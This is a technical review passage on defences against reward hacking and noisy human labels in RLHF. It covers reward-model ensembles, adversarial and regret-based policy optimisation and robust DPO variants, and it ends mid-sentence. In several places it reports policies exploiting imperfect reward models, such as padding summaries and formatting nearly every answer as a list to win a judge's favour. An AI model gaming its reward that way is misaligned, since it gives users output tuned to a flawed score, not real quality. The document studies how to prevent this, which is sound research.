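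Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to measure true quality. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. When they picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses, the two pessimistic rules showed no reward hacking, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it required β = 0.2, which reduced quality considerably.

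### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one expression. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for a response; in an ensemble, each member's score has probability 1/K. The adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, but must pay β·KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The *effective reward* is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) }.

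The rearrangement that gave the optimal policy for the standard objective works here too. Let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define Q*(r) = p(r)·exp(−r/β)/Z, which shifts probability toward low rewards. Then

E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) = β·KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β·log Z.

The right-hand side is smallest at Q = Q*, where the KL term is zero, so

r̃ = −β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change p, and r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, changes cost nothing, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and r̃ approaches the minimum. Expanding the logarithm gives the cases in between:

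r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of p, and κ₃ measures how lopsided it is. For a Gaussian, every term after the second is zero, which leaves the variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β).

Real ensembles can be far from Gaussian. Suppose eight of ten models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance, dividing by ten, is 2.56.

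| β | Exact effective reward | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At β = 10, the Gaussian formula and the exact expression nearly agree. At β = 1, the Gaussian formula is too optimistic because it ignores the skew of the scores. At β = 0.25, it gives −3.92, which is below the score of every model in the ensemble, so no weighting of the ten models could produce it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, arguing that a few scores are not enough to estimate the higher terms reliably and that one low score can dominate the exact expression.

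The derivation doesn't require the adversary's coefficient to equal the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty. The KL coefficient sets how far the policy may move from the reference policy, while the adversary's sets how far the rewards may move from the developer's best estimate. Hahami and colleagues tie them for simplicity and note that one could use a multiple of β instead. This choice has large consequences at the values of β that people use. With β = 0.01, the setting that worked for Coste and colleagues, the tied formula gives λ = 50, whereas they report using λ = 0.5 for picking the best of many responses and λ = 0.1 in reinforcement learning. The exact expression can exceed the lowest score by at most β·log K, which is 0.016 for five models at β = 0.01, so tying the coefficients amounts in practice to using the minimum rule.

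Uncertainty alone doesn't justify pessimism either. A policy's expected reward is linear in the scores, so if p is right, maximising the mean score gives the highest expected reward. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, β·log E[exp(r/β)], by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging it over p. This version raises the reward of uncertain responses and gives 1.78 for the ten models above at β = 1. The case for pessimism is that p may be wrong, particularly for the responses that training makes common.

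### AdvPO: a confidence region for the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid the cost of an ensemble by varying only the last layer of one reward model. As before, z is the vector of features that the network computes for a response, and w·z is its score. Their method, AdvPO, uses the uncertainty set

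(w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ ε²,

where ŵ holds the fitted weights and M is the sum of z·zᵀ over both responses in every training comparison, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The set is narrow in feature directions that are common in the data and wide in rare ones.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the network is infinitely wide and meets a further technical condition, a set of this form contains the best weights with a chosen probability and the remaining error in the reward is bounded. In the experiments, they tried 1, 5, 10 and 15 for ε² and kept the value that stopped uncertainty from rising late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. Because they did not compute this radius from the theorem, the stated probability does not apply to it.

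Another weakness of the matrix is that it adds up the features of single responses, while comparisons give information only about differences. If both responses in every training pair are polite, the data cannot be used to estimate how much politeness is worth, yet each pair adds to M in that direction and narrows the set there. The reward of a policy that stopped being polite would then look much less uncertain than it is. The Laplace posterior avoids this problem because it uses feature differences.

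AdvPO also subtracts the score of a reference response y_ref, which can be a response that labellers preferred or one from the model before reinforcement learning. Let g = E_π[z] − E[z_ref] be the average difference in features between the policy's responses and the reference responses. The adversary minimises w·g over the set. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the minimum is

ŵ·g − ε·√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

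The first term is the policy's estimated lead over the reference responses. The second is the penalty, which is zero when the policy's responses and the reference responses have the same average features. The reference responses thus provide the missing zero point and keep the penalty from growing merely because all responses have large features.

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPO with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, in both orders, and people decided the cases where its judgements conflicted or it declared a tie. On summaries of Reddit posts, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons with PPO and lost 18%. On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, it won 31% and lost 20%, and the rest were ties. Much of the gain in summarisation may come from the reference responses. Against a version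 of PPO that also used them, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%, a gap that could be chance with only 100 prompts. AdvPO without reference responses won 17% of comparisons with the full version and lost 74%.

### The gradient under a shared adversary

AdvPO's adversary picks one set of weights for all responses. To see what this does to training, differentiate the worst-case value with respect to the policy's parameters, leaving out the KL penalty. The reference responses are fixed, so ∇g = E[z(y)·∇log π(y)], and the chain rule gives

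gradient = E[(ŵ·z(y) − u·z(y))·∇log π(y)], where u = ε·M⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

This is the ordinary policy gradient with ŵ − u in place of ŵ. The vector u depends on the average response and is the same for every response in the update. Ono and colleagues derive the simplest case, in which M is the identity matrix and there are no reference responses, so u has length ε and points along the policy's average features.

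Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often. Response A has features (2, 2) and B has features (2, −2), the fitted weights are (1, 0.1), and ε = 1. A scores 2.2 and B scores 1.8. The average features are (2, 0), so u = (1, 0) and the worst-case weights are (0, 0.1). Under these weights A scores 0.2 and B scores −0.2. Both scores have fallen by 2, so the gap is still 0.4 and the advantages are unchanged. However, lowering the second fitted weight by slightly more than 0.1, which is well within the set, would put B ahead.

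Ono and colleagues object that a response whose ranking is certain gets the same penalty as one whose ranking a small change could reverse. That happens here, though in general the penalty u·z(y) differs between responses. It varies with how far a response's features point along u, not with how reliable the response's score is. Ono and colleagues therefore give each response a separate adversary.

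As training makes A more common, however, the average features shift toward A and the shared adversary begins to lower the second weight. When A makes up 55% of responses, the worst-case weights score A and B equally, so the gradient is zero. The max-min policy therefore ends up hedging between the two responses, although the first update showed no sign of this.

For the same set, sharing an adversary is also less pessimistic than penalising each response for its own uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues prove this from the fact that the length of an average vector is at most the average of the lengths. In the example, the shared penalty is 2, while separate penalties would average 2.83. The proof doesn't show that the resulting policy is better.

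### Evidence of excessive caution

Pessimistic training can produce a worse policy than training that ignores uncertainty. Ono and colleagues compared several methods with Dr.GRPO, whose only protection is a KL penalty. The variance-penalised ensemble produced a worse policy than Dr.GRPO in all four summarisation settings. With the smallest model, its summaries beat human-written ones 6.1% of the time, against 21.0% for Dr.GRPO. The ensemble did better than Dr.GRPO in both settings on AlpacaFarm, a test of following instructions. AdvPO did better than Dr.GRPO in five of the six settings, though in one of them by only a tenth of a point. Ono and colleagues built each ensemble from three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, so some of the ensemble's poor results may be due to weaker reward models rather than pessimism.

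The KL penalty is a crude form of pessimism, since it treats all responses far from the reference policy as suspect. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give pessimistic scores and then trains the policy with no KL penalty. Some of the resulting policies were good despite being far from the reference policy, and a strong KL penalty would have ruled them out. In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, by Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), a policy trained with REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method, stayed closer to the reference policy than the pessimistic policies did but, unlike them, padded its summaries. Distance from the reference policy is therefore a poor guide to reward hacking. Developers still can't always drop the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues cut β to 0.001, true quality collapsed even with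 their safeguard in place.

### Minimising worst-case regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the max-min objective is cautious about the wrong quantity. They minimise the worst-case *regret*, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy under the same reward model:

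minimise over π: max over r in R of { best expected reward under r − expected reward of π under r }.

Regret does not depend on where zero lies, because a constant added to every score cancels. In the first example of this section, A scored 1 higher than B under one model and 3 lower under the other. For all three choices of zero, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret produces A a quarter of the time. Its regret is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 if A is better and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 if B is better.

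Wang and colleagues define a set of plausible reward distributions using the Wasserstein distance in the title, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Only the mean reward affects a policy's expected reward, so for a single prompt the set reduces to all scores s_i with Σ|s_i − r_i| ≤ ε, where r_i is the proxy's score for response i. The adversary can therefore change the scores by at most ε in total.

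An adversary who wants to lower the policy's expected reward spends the whole budget on reducing the score of its most common response. The worst-case value is therefore

Σ π_i·r_i − ε·max π_i.

The penalty depends on how concentrated the policy is, and ignores which response it is concentrated on. An adversary who wants to maximise regret instead raises the score of one response j that the policy produces too seldom. The best policy then earns r_j + ε by always producing j, while the current policy gains only ε·π_j from the change. The worst-case regret is

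ε + max over j of (r_j − ε·π_j) − Σ π_i·r_i.

Suppose three responses have proxy scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, and ε = 4. The two criteria lead to quite different policies.

| | Best worst-case value | Smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of response 1 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Probability of response 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Probability of response 3 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Expected proxy reward | 1.17 | 1.71 |
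| Worst-case value | −0.17 | −0.46 |
| Worst-case regret | 3.50 | 2.13 |

The max-min policy produces the lowest-scoring response a third of the time, only to avoid depending on any one response. The regret policy puts most of its probability on the two high-scoring responses. As ε shrinks to zero, the regret policy puts all its probability on the top response, and as ε grows without limit, it approaches equal probabilities.

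Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the max-min policy's for every ε, provided that the proxy ranks all the responses correctly. That condition removes the problem both methods are meant to solve, because with a correct ranking it would be best to always produce the top response, and hedging would only lower the reward. When the proxy's top response is a mistake, the max-min policy can do better. For example, if the true reward of response 1 in the table is −2, a change that uses the adversary's whole budget, the regret policy's true reward is −0.46 and the max-min policy's is −0.17.

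To train a language model this way, Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the reward that is larger for responses with high proxy scores and low probability. They can't list every response, so they estimate the bonus from the sampled group, rescaling the probabilities within it, and they let ε grow with the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. The theorem does not cover these approximations. The bonus could also encourage the policy to exploit the reward model, since a new exploit will at first be both rare and high-scoring.

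The policy had half a billion parameters and was trained against a small proxy reward model that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. Results are averaged over five runs. The table gives each method's highest gold reward during training, measured as improvement over the initial policy.

| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, smoothed bonus and growing ε | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
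| PPO | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus for a single response | 1.17 |
| Variance-penalised ensemble | 1.00 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Both regret methods clearly beat the worst-case value method, which supports the criticism that the latter is too cautious. But the simpler regret method did slightly worse than GRPO with no protection, so the other regret method's advantage over GRPO depends on the smoothed bonus and growing ε as well as on the change of criterion. These results are also peak scores, and a developer without a gold model would not know when to stop training. Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune the other settings.

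### What the data must cover

Guarantees for pessimistic training compare the trained policy with policies whose responses the data cover. Let μ be the distribution of responses in the preference data, and suppose that every reward model in R, including the true one, differs from the fitted model by at most ε on average over μ. Take any competing policy π that produces no response more than C times as often as μ does. Its expected reward under any model in R can differ from its expected reward under the fitted model by at most C·ε. Its worst-case value is therefore at most 2C·ε below its true value. The max-min policy π̂ has the highest worst-case value of all, and its true value is at least as high as that, so

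true value of π̂ ≥ true value of π − 2C·ε.

Wang and colleagues state this bound for the best policy within a given distance of the initial one, with no KL penalty in the objective. The bound places no condition on how well the data cover π̂, which is the main attraction of pessimism. Its condition on the competitor π is demanding, though, because probability ratios multiply across tokens. With ε = 0.01 and C = 5, π̂ is at most 0.1 worse than π, but at the ratio of about 17,000 in the earlier 200-token example, the bound allows a shortfall of 340.

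Responses that the data don't cover cause more trouble when the uncertain model compares pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. Gupta and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the data show that the first always beats the second but include no comparisons with the third. A pessimistic reward model can give the third response a low score, so the policy avoids it. With pairwise preferences, the adversary picks both an opponent and a plausible preference model. If the policy never produces the third response, the adversary always plays it and picks a model in which it wins. The policy's best defence is to produce the third response half the time.

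Their remedy is to restrict the opponent to policies that the data cover. They call a set of policies covered, with constant C ≥ 1, if the following holds for any two policies in the set and any two plausible preference models. The average squared disagreement between the models, on pairs of responses from the two policies, must be at most C times what it is on pairs drawn from the data. Every policy that produces no response more than √C times as often as the data do qualifies. Suppose that the true preferences are among the plausible ones, and that any two plausible models differ by at most ε on average over pairs from the data. Then, against any covered policy π,

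P(π̂ preferred to π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(C·ε).

With C = 4 and ε = 0.001, the trained policy is preferred at least 37% of the time. Once C·ε reaches 1/16, the bound is zero or less and guarantees nothing. The proof also leaves out the KL penalty.

Gupta and colleagues' practical algorithms replace the covered set with a KL penalty on the opponent. In their language-model experiments, they dropped the part of the penalty that depends on the data, because the data and the reference policy were similar. PRPO, the version for reward models, updates the reward model against the current policy and penalises changes to its original predictions on pairs drawn from the policy that supplied the preference data. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the judge, preferred PRPO's summaries to REINFORCE's 58% of the time. On requests for help, it preferred PRPO's answers only 46% of the time, although REINFORCE had come to format nearly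 every answer as a list and wrote answers about 50% longer. PRPO did neither, but the judge tended to favour long answers full of lists.

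## Optimising for the worst plausible preferences

Some robust methods leave out the reward model and treat the comparisons themselves as uncertain. Most of them modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the recorded comparisons.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy π* to give the reward:

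r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

The term with Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward differences that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. The policy therefore acts as its own preference model, with P(y preferred to y′) = σ(m) and

m = β·[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))].

We call m the policy's *margin* for y over y′. DPO minimises the average of −log σ(m) over the comparisons, where y is the response the labeller preferred.

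A small training step pushes the margin m upward with strength 1 − σ(m). This push is stronger when the policy ranks a pair opposite to the labeller than when their rankings match. A mislabelled pair that the policy would otherwise rank correctly therefore gets an especially strong push in the wrong direction.

Reversing a label adds exactly m to the loss, changing it from −log σ(m) to −log σ(−m). This identity shortens the worst-case calculations below.

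### What the adversary may change

Collecting a comparison involves drawing a prompt, having a model write two responses, and labelling the pair. Distributionally robust DPO minimises the highest expected loss over a set of data distributions around the recorded one. The choice of set depends on which of these steps the developer distrusts. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) lets the prompt, responses and label all vary together, because future users may differ from the people who supplied the data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) focuses mainly on new kinds of prompt. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lets only the label vary.

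The developer must also choose how to measure distance from the recorded data. Take the KL divergence first. Suppose the adversary gives comparison i a weight w_i in place of 1/n and wants the highest weighted loss Σ w_i·ℓ_i, subject to a limit ε on the divergence from equal weights. We can replace the limit with a price τ per unit of divergence. The calculation is then the one that gave the effective reward for an ensemble, with losses in place of negative rewards, and the answer is

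w_i ∝ exp(ℓ_i/τ).

A larger ε corresponds to a smaller τ and more unequal weights. Xu and colleagues call the resulting algorithm KLDPO. The developer sets τ by hand, and the algorithm then repeatedly computes these weights from the current losses and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.

Mandal and colleagues use total variation, which lets the adversary move a share ε of the total weight freely among the comparisons. In the worst case, it takes that share from the comparisons with the lowest losses and puts it all on the one with the highest.

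| Margin | Loss | Weight in DPO | Total variation, ε = 0.25 | KL, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.107 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.156 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.655 |

Both rules only reweight recorded comparisons. Mandal and colleagues apply theirs within each small batch. Each weight applies to a comparison's prompt, responses and label together, so a set intended for unusual prompts also gives more weight to mislabelled pairs.

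With a Wasserstein set, the adversary can move each comparison to a nearby point, creating examples that nobody recorded. The exact worst case is too hard to compute when the policy is a language model, so Xu and colleagues approximate it by adding a penalty to the DPO loss, based on how steeply the loss changes when the example changes slightly. The theorem behind this approximation assumes that the set's radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons, n, grows. It therefore justifies the penalty for errors about as large as sampling noise, but not for a shift of fixed size, such as a new population of users.

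### What a high loss means

Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, is also meant to optimise against the worst case, but its formula does the opposite. Its loss is

−b·log E[exp(−ℓ/b)], with b a positive constant.

This is the same expression that gave an ensemble's effective reward, so it equals the *lowest* value of the weighted loss plus b times the divergence. It is never above the ordinary average loss, whereas the worst-case loss is never below that average. At b = 1, the four comparisons in the table get weights of 0.414, 0.317, 0.217 and 0.052, with the smallest weight going to the comparison that KLDPO weights most heavily.

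Whether a high-loss comparison should get less weight or more depends on why its loss is high. If labellers sometimes press the wrong button, a high loss is evidence of a mistake, and the developer should trust the comparison less. If the comparison records the real preference of a minority, or a kind of prompt that will be common later, the policy should learn more from it. The developer can't tell which case applies from the loss alone.

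Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogues and flipped up to 40% of the labels. With no flips, DPO ranked 63.6% of test pairs correctly and Dr. DPO 66.2%. With 40% flipped, DPO ranked 55.2% correctly and Dr. DPO 58.8%. GPT-4 also compared the policies' responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. Dr. DPO's win rate in this comparison rose from 56.7% to 61.7% as the labels got worse, while DPO's fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. More wrong labels should not improve a policy, so the rise is a reason for caution about the size of Dr. DPO's advantage.

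Xu and colleagues instead tested a change of preferences. They trained small GPT-2 models on labels that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then evaluated them as the target moved toward anger. DPO's performance fell, while the two robust methods held steady. They also trained Llama models on pairs chosen by a reward model and ran standard capability tests. With the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO at τ = 0.01 scored higher than DPO on following instructions (0.75 against 0.62) and mathematics (0.22 against 0.03), but lower on multistep reasoning (0.36 against 0.44). The large gap in mathematics may mean that DPO had damaged an ability the model already had.

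Mandal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 400,000 comparisons. On one unfamiliar dataset, MT-Bench, robust DPO peaked at 64.4 with ε = 0.4, up from 61.1 for ordinary DPO. On another, HHH Alignment, it rose from 69.2 to 70.6 at ε = 0.8, then fell to 64.5 at ε = 1. On familiar data it kept improving up to ε = 1, where the adversary puts all the weight on the hardest comparison in each batch. Robustness to new prompts can't explain that gain, and perhaps the hard comparisons sped up learning. Reward models trained the same way got worse at lower values of ε. Their average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at ε = 0.2, then dropped to 61.0% at ε = 0.4 and 46.4% at ε = 1.

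The theory for these methods concerns how well training finds the robust optimum. Xu and colleagues consider policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from the normalising constant. They assume that every distribution in the set contains comparisons that vary in all feature directions. Then the error in the fitted parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four. They leave open whether a better analysis would remove the difference. The theorem applies to a set that has already been chosen, so it is not evidence that the set contains future users' preferences.

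*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses a separate set and radius for changes in the mix of user groups, the prompts within a group, and the labels for a given pair. This prevents the adversary from using an allowance for label errors to choose strange prompts. The label set lets a share ε of the probability move to the other label, which by the identity above adds ε·m to the loss whenever m is positive. The convergence rate is also n^(−1/4), but here n is the size of the smallest group, so a group with 100 comparisons limits the guarantee however much data the other groups have.

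### DPO-PRO: an adversary that changes only labels

Kim and colleagues argue that developers know and control where their prompts and responses come from, and can collect more. Disagreement and inconsistency among labellers persist however much data developers collect. An adversary that can change prompts and responses as well as labels can also concentrate on prompts that hardly ever occur, which makes the policy needlessly cautious. Their method, DPO-PRO, lets the adversary change only the labels, so it offers no protection against unfamiliar prompts.

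It needs a *soft label* q for each pair, an estimate of the probability that people prefer the first response. This could be the share of several labellers, or a probability from a language model acting as judge. The adversary may replace q with any probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ε·q(1 − q).

The expected loss under p is p·(−log σ(m)) + (1 − p)·(−log σ(−m)), which by the identity equals −log σ(−m) − p·m. This is a straight line in p, so the worst p lies at one end of the allowed interval. If the policy favours the first response, m is positive and the adversary lowers p by δ = √(ε·q(1 − q)), or to zero if that comes first. If m is negative, it raises p by the same amount, up to 1. Either way, apart from those limits,

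robust loss = DPO loss + δ·|m|.

The adversary thus acts as a penalty on confident rankings that is largest when people are evenly split. Suppose q is above one half and the policy can set each margin separately. For positive m, the slope of the robust loss is σ(m) − q + δ, so the minimum is at σ(m) = q − δ if q − δ is above one half, and at m = 0 otherwise. The table shows the result for ε = 0.1.

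| Soft label q | Preference probability the policy learns |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

If fewer than about 65% of people agree on a pair, DPO-PRO trains the policy to have no preference between the two responses. With a single vote per pair, q is 0 or 1 and δ is zero, so DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO and gives no protection. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with a slightly smaller number in that case, which applies the same penalty rate to every pair. DPO-PRO also makes almost no correction when a judge assigns 99% probability to a wrong answer, so it protects only against uncertainty that is already present in the labels.

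They tested it on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, with soft labels from a reward model. They mixed each label with its reverse, as if 30% or 60% of judgements had been switched. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the same reward model, without the noise, scored the policy's response above the dataset's preferred response.

| Method | No noise | 30% switched | 60% switched |
|---|---|---|---|
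| DPO-PRO, ε = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ε = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, ε = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |

At 30% noise, all three versions of DPO-PRO are behind both competitors on this measure, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO wins at every noise level. Its clearest win is at 60%, where the mixed labels favour the *worse* response of each pair. A method that learns less from such labels will do better, so this result is weak evidence that DPO-PRO can extract the right preferences from noisy data. The comparison with Dr. DPO is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives that method's loss with the opposite sign in the exponent, which would make it a worst-case method like KLDPO.

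A second experiment used data from ARMMAN, an Indian maternal-health charity. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote rules for deciding which mothers should get a call from a health worker, and GPT-4o-mini judged the simulated outcomes. With 30% of judgements switched, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons with the rules in the training data, against 45.0% for DPO. Without noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3%, against 55.0% for DPO. As with Dr. DPO, DPO-PRO's improvement under added noise is hard to explain and suggests that the evaluation is unreliable.

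### RE-PO: estimating which labels are right

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use no adversary. They assume that each comparison has a true label, that annotator k records it correctly with probability a_k, and that the policy's own prediction shows which label is likely to be true. Let p be the policy's probability for the recorded preference. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is right is

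w = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

The loss then counts the recorded label with weight w and the opposite label with weight 1 − w. After each batch, the estimate of a_k moves slightly toward the average w of that annotator's labels. Alternating between estimating w and a_k is a version of expectation-maximisation, which statisticians have long used to estimate how reliable observers are.

For DPO, the pull on the margin changes from 1 − p to w − p. The table assumes an annotator is right 90% of the time.

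| Policy's probability for the recorded preference | Weight w | Pull in DPO | Pull in RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

Cao and colleagues describe a low weight as turning the update around, toward the opposite label. The formula doesn't bear this out. Substituting w gives

w − p = p(1 − p)(2a − 1) / (p·a + (1 − p)(1 − a)),

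which is positive for any annotator who is right more than half the time. RE-PO weakens the pull of a suspicious label almost to nothing, but never reverses it.

RE-PO makes a statistical correction that produces one best estimate, whereas a worst-case certificate covers every model in a set. The estimate is good only if RE-PO's model of annotator errors is right, and that model assumes that each annotator's reliability is the same on every pair. If persuasive wrong answers fool most annotators, their labels will agree with one another, so RE-PO will treat them as reliable and the policy will learn from them. RE-PO will also treat an annotator with sincere but unusual tastes as unreliable.

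The paper proves that repeated updates recover each annotator's true reliability from any starting value. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that already matches the true preferences, which is what training is supposed to achieve. Without the assumption about the model, the comparisons alone can't show that most annotators are right, and the same limitation applies to Liu, Lu and Sun's model of labeller reliability. Cao and colleagues rely on starting from a model with reasonable preferences, and acknowledge that a badly misaligned one could make RE-PO treat the wrong labels as reliable.

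The main RE-PO experiments used data without annotator names and treated all the labels as one person's. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with reference answers and the win rate is corrected for length, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Much of the Mistral gain depended on the initial guess for a, which was 0.9 in the main runs. With 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the win rate was about 31%. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, beat RE-PO in a few cases when combined with other training losses. On a dataset with 227 identified annotators, where RE-PO can rate each one separately, the gains over DPO were 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama.

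### LatentCP-DPO: a calibrated set of preferences

The methods above leave the developer to choose the radius of the set or the initial reliability. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal calibration to build a set with a known chance of containing the truth. Only people's labels are visible, so the construction goes from those labels to the rewards behind them.

1. **Pilot policy.** Train a policy with DPO on part of the labelled data.
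2. **Label sets.** On a separate labelled part, find the threshold at which the pilot policy's predictions miss the actual label with probability at most γ. For a new pair, keep every label that the pilot finds likely enough. The result may contain one label, both or neither.
3. **Reward sets.** Choose a larger miss rate α. Keep every reward difference under which a random label would fall in the label set with probability at least 1 − γ/α. If no difference qualifies, allow all of them.

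Suppose γ = 0.04 and α = 0.2, so that γ/α = 0.2. If the label set contains only "first response preferred", the reward set contains every reward difference that gives this label a probability of at least 80%. This means the first response's reward exceeds the second's by at least log 4, or about 1.39.

The final policy trains on further pairs that nobody has labelled, maximising the worst-case expected log-likelihood over each reward set. By the same identity as before, if the label set contains only the first response, the objective for that pair is

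log σ(m) − (γ/α)·max(m, 0).

In the example, it is highest when σ(m) = 0.8. If the set contains both labels or neither, the adversary can choose any probability, and the best margin is zero. The unlabelled pairs add no new judgements about which response is better. The pilot policy's predictions indicate which response to favour, and the calibration determines whether those predictions are used.

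The coverage guarantee takes two lines to prove. Whenever the true reward difference lies outside the reward set, the actual label has a probability of more than γ/α of falling outside the label set. Labels fall outside at most a fraction γ of the time overall, so

P(true difference outside the set)·γ/α ≤ γ,

and the probability on the left is at most α.

This limit holds for a finite calibration set but, like the coverage of conformal intervals, only on average over pairs and only if new pairs come from the same distribution as the calibration pairs. It also depends on the Bradley-Terry model being correct. If the true label probabilities differ from the model's by Δ on average, the limit becomes α·(1 + Δ/γ). In the example, an average error of four percentage points doubles the limit to 0.4.

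Liu and colleagues prove a second bound, on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one under the KL-penalised objective, because coverage of the rewards doesn't by itself make the policy good. The shortfall is at most a constant times the sum of three errors: one from the possibility that the policy class excludes the best policy, one from the calibrated sets, and one proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of unlabelled pairs. The constant grows when the data represent the policies' responses poorly, and it must be finite for every policy in the class. The bound for max-min rewards had no such condition on the trained policy.

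More unlabelled data can't remove the second error. If people prefer a response 95% of the time, the objective's target in the example is still 80%. Liu and colleagues prove that in one constructed case the shortfall stays above a fixed level as n grows. In their synthetic tests, the shortfall fell with n and then levelled off above zero. The shortfall was larger when the adversary was allowed every possible ranking, so the calibration helped.

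On real data the benefit was small. The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses, with six responses per prompt and a version of the method for complete rankings. The policy ordered 66.6% of pairs correctly, against 66.5% for DPO. Its sets of plausible rankings could be 2.8% smaller than DPO's for the same coverage. These runs used γ = 0.2 and α = 0.3. In the version for pairs, those values would give γ/α = 0.67, and the best margin would be zero on every pair.

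### Robust Nash Alignment: preferences without scores

All the methods so far assume that each response has an underlying score. But no scores can represent preferences that form a cycle, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 60% to 40%. *Nash learning* avoids scores by looking for a policy that is hard to beat. In this example, a policy that always produces A loses 60% of the time to one that always produces C, while a policy that produces all three equally often wins half the time against any other policy.

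Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, add uncertainty about the percentages. For a fixed list of responses, let p*_ij be the estimated probability that people prefer i to j. The uncertainty set contains all tables of probabilities p with

Σ [p_ij·log(p_ij/p*_ij) + (1 − p_ij)·log((1 − p_ij)/(1 − p*_ij))] ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all pairs. Each term is the KL divergence between two biased coins. Turning a majority of 52.5% into a tie costs 0.001, a majority of 75% costs 0.14, and one of 90% costs 0.51. Slim majorities are therefore the first to go. All pairs share the budget, so a realistic radius has to grow with the length of the list. An error of five points on an evenly split pair costs 0.005, but the same error on all 28 pairs among eight responses costs 0.14.

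The policy π plays against an adversary who picks both an opponent ν and a table p from the set:

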